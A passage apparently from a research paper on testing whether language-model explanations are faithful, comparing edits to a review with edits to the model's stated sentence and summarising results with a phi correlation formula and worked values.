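| Sentiment determines the digit directly | Same | Changes | Same |
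| The model always writes the same sentence and follows it | Same | Same | Changes |

Editing only the sentence can't show whether the model chose it based on punctuation or sentiment, because the digit changes with the sentence in both cases. Editing only the review shows which feature matters, but not whether the model needed the sentence. If punctuation determines the digit directly, the template names the right feature even though the model's sentence has no effect. The explanation would then have explanatory faithfulness but not causal faithfulness.

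The correlation φ can summarise the edits to the review. Suppose the researcher makes equal numbers of punctuation edits and sentiment edits. The template always mentions punctuation and never sentiment, so E is 1 for every punctuation edit and 0 for every sentiment edit. If p is the share of punctuation edits that change the digit and q is the share of sentiment edits that do, then

φ = (p − q) / √((p + q)(2 − p − q)).

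If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, φ is 0.8, and the template is a fairly good guide to what decides the answers. If the values are reversed, φ is −0.8, and the template is misleading as an explanation. If p and q are equal, φ is 0, unless both are 0 or both are 1, when it is undefined. Reporting p and q as well as φ would distinguish a model that rarely changes its answer from one that uses both features.

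These edits would be particularly useful for interpreting the h-accuracy scores near 50% in the GPT-3 experiment. A model that gives every review the same digit would have p = q = 0, while one that uses punctuation for half the reviews and sentiment for the other half would have p = q = 0.5.

Some features are harder to edit than punctuation. A researcher could lengthen a review without changing its sentiment by adding a neutral remark about the day of the visit. Word overlap is more difficult, because replacing a word in one of the sentences may also change whether the first entails the second. Even an exclamation mark can make praise sound warmer, so the researcher should check that the edited review still expresses the same opinion.

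Editing the sentence has a further problem in models that reason before they reply. The hidden reasoning may already have determined the digit, so changing the visible sentence might have no effect even if punctuation decided the answer. Editing the review avoids this problem because the model redoes its hidden reasoning on the new text.
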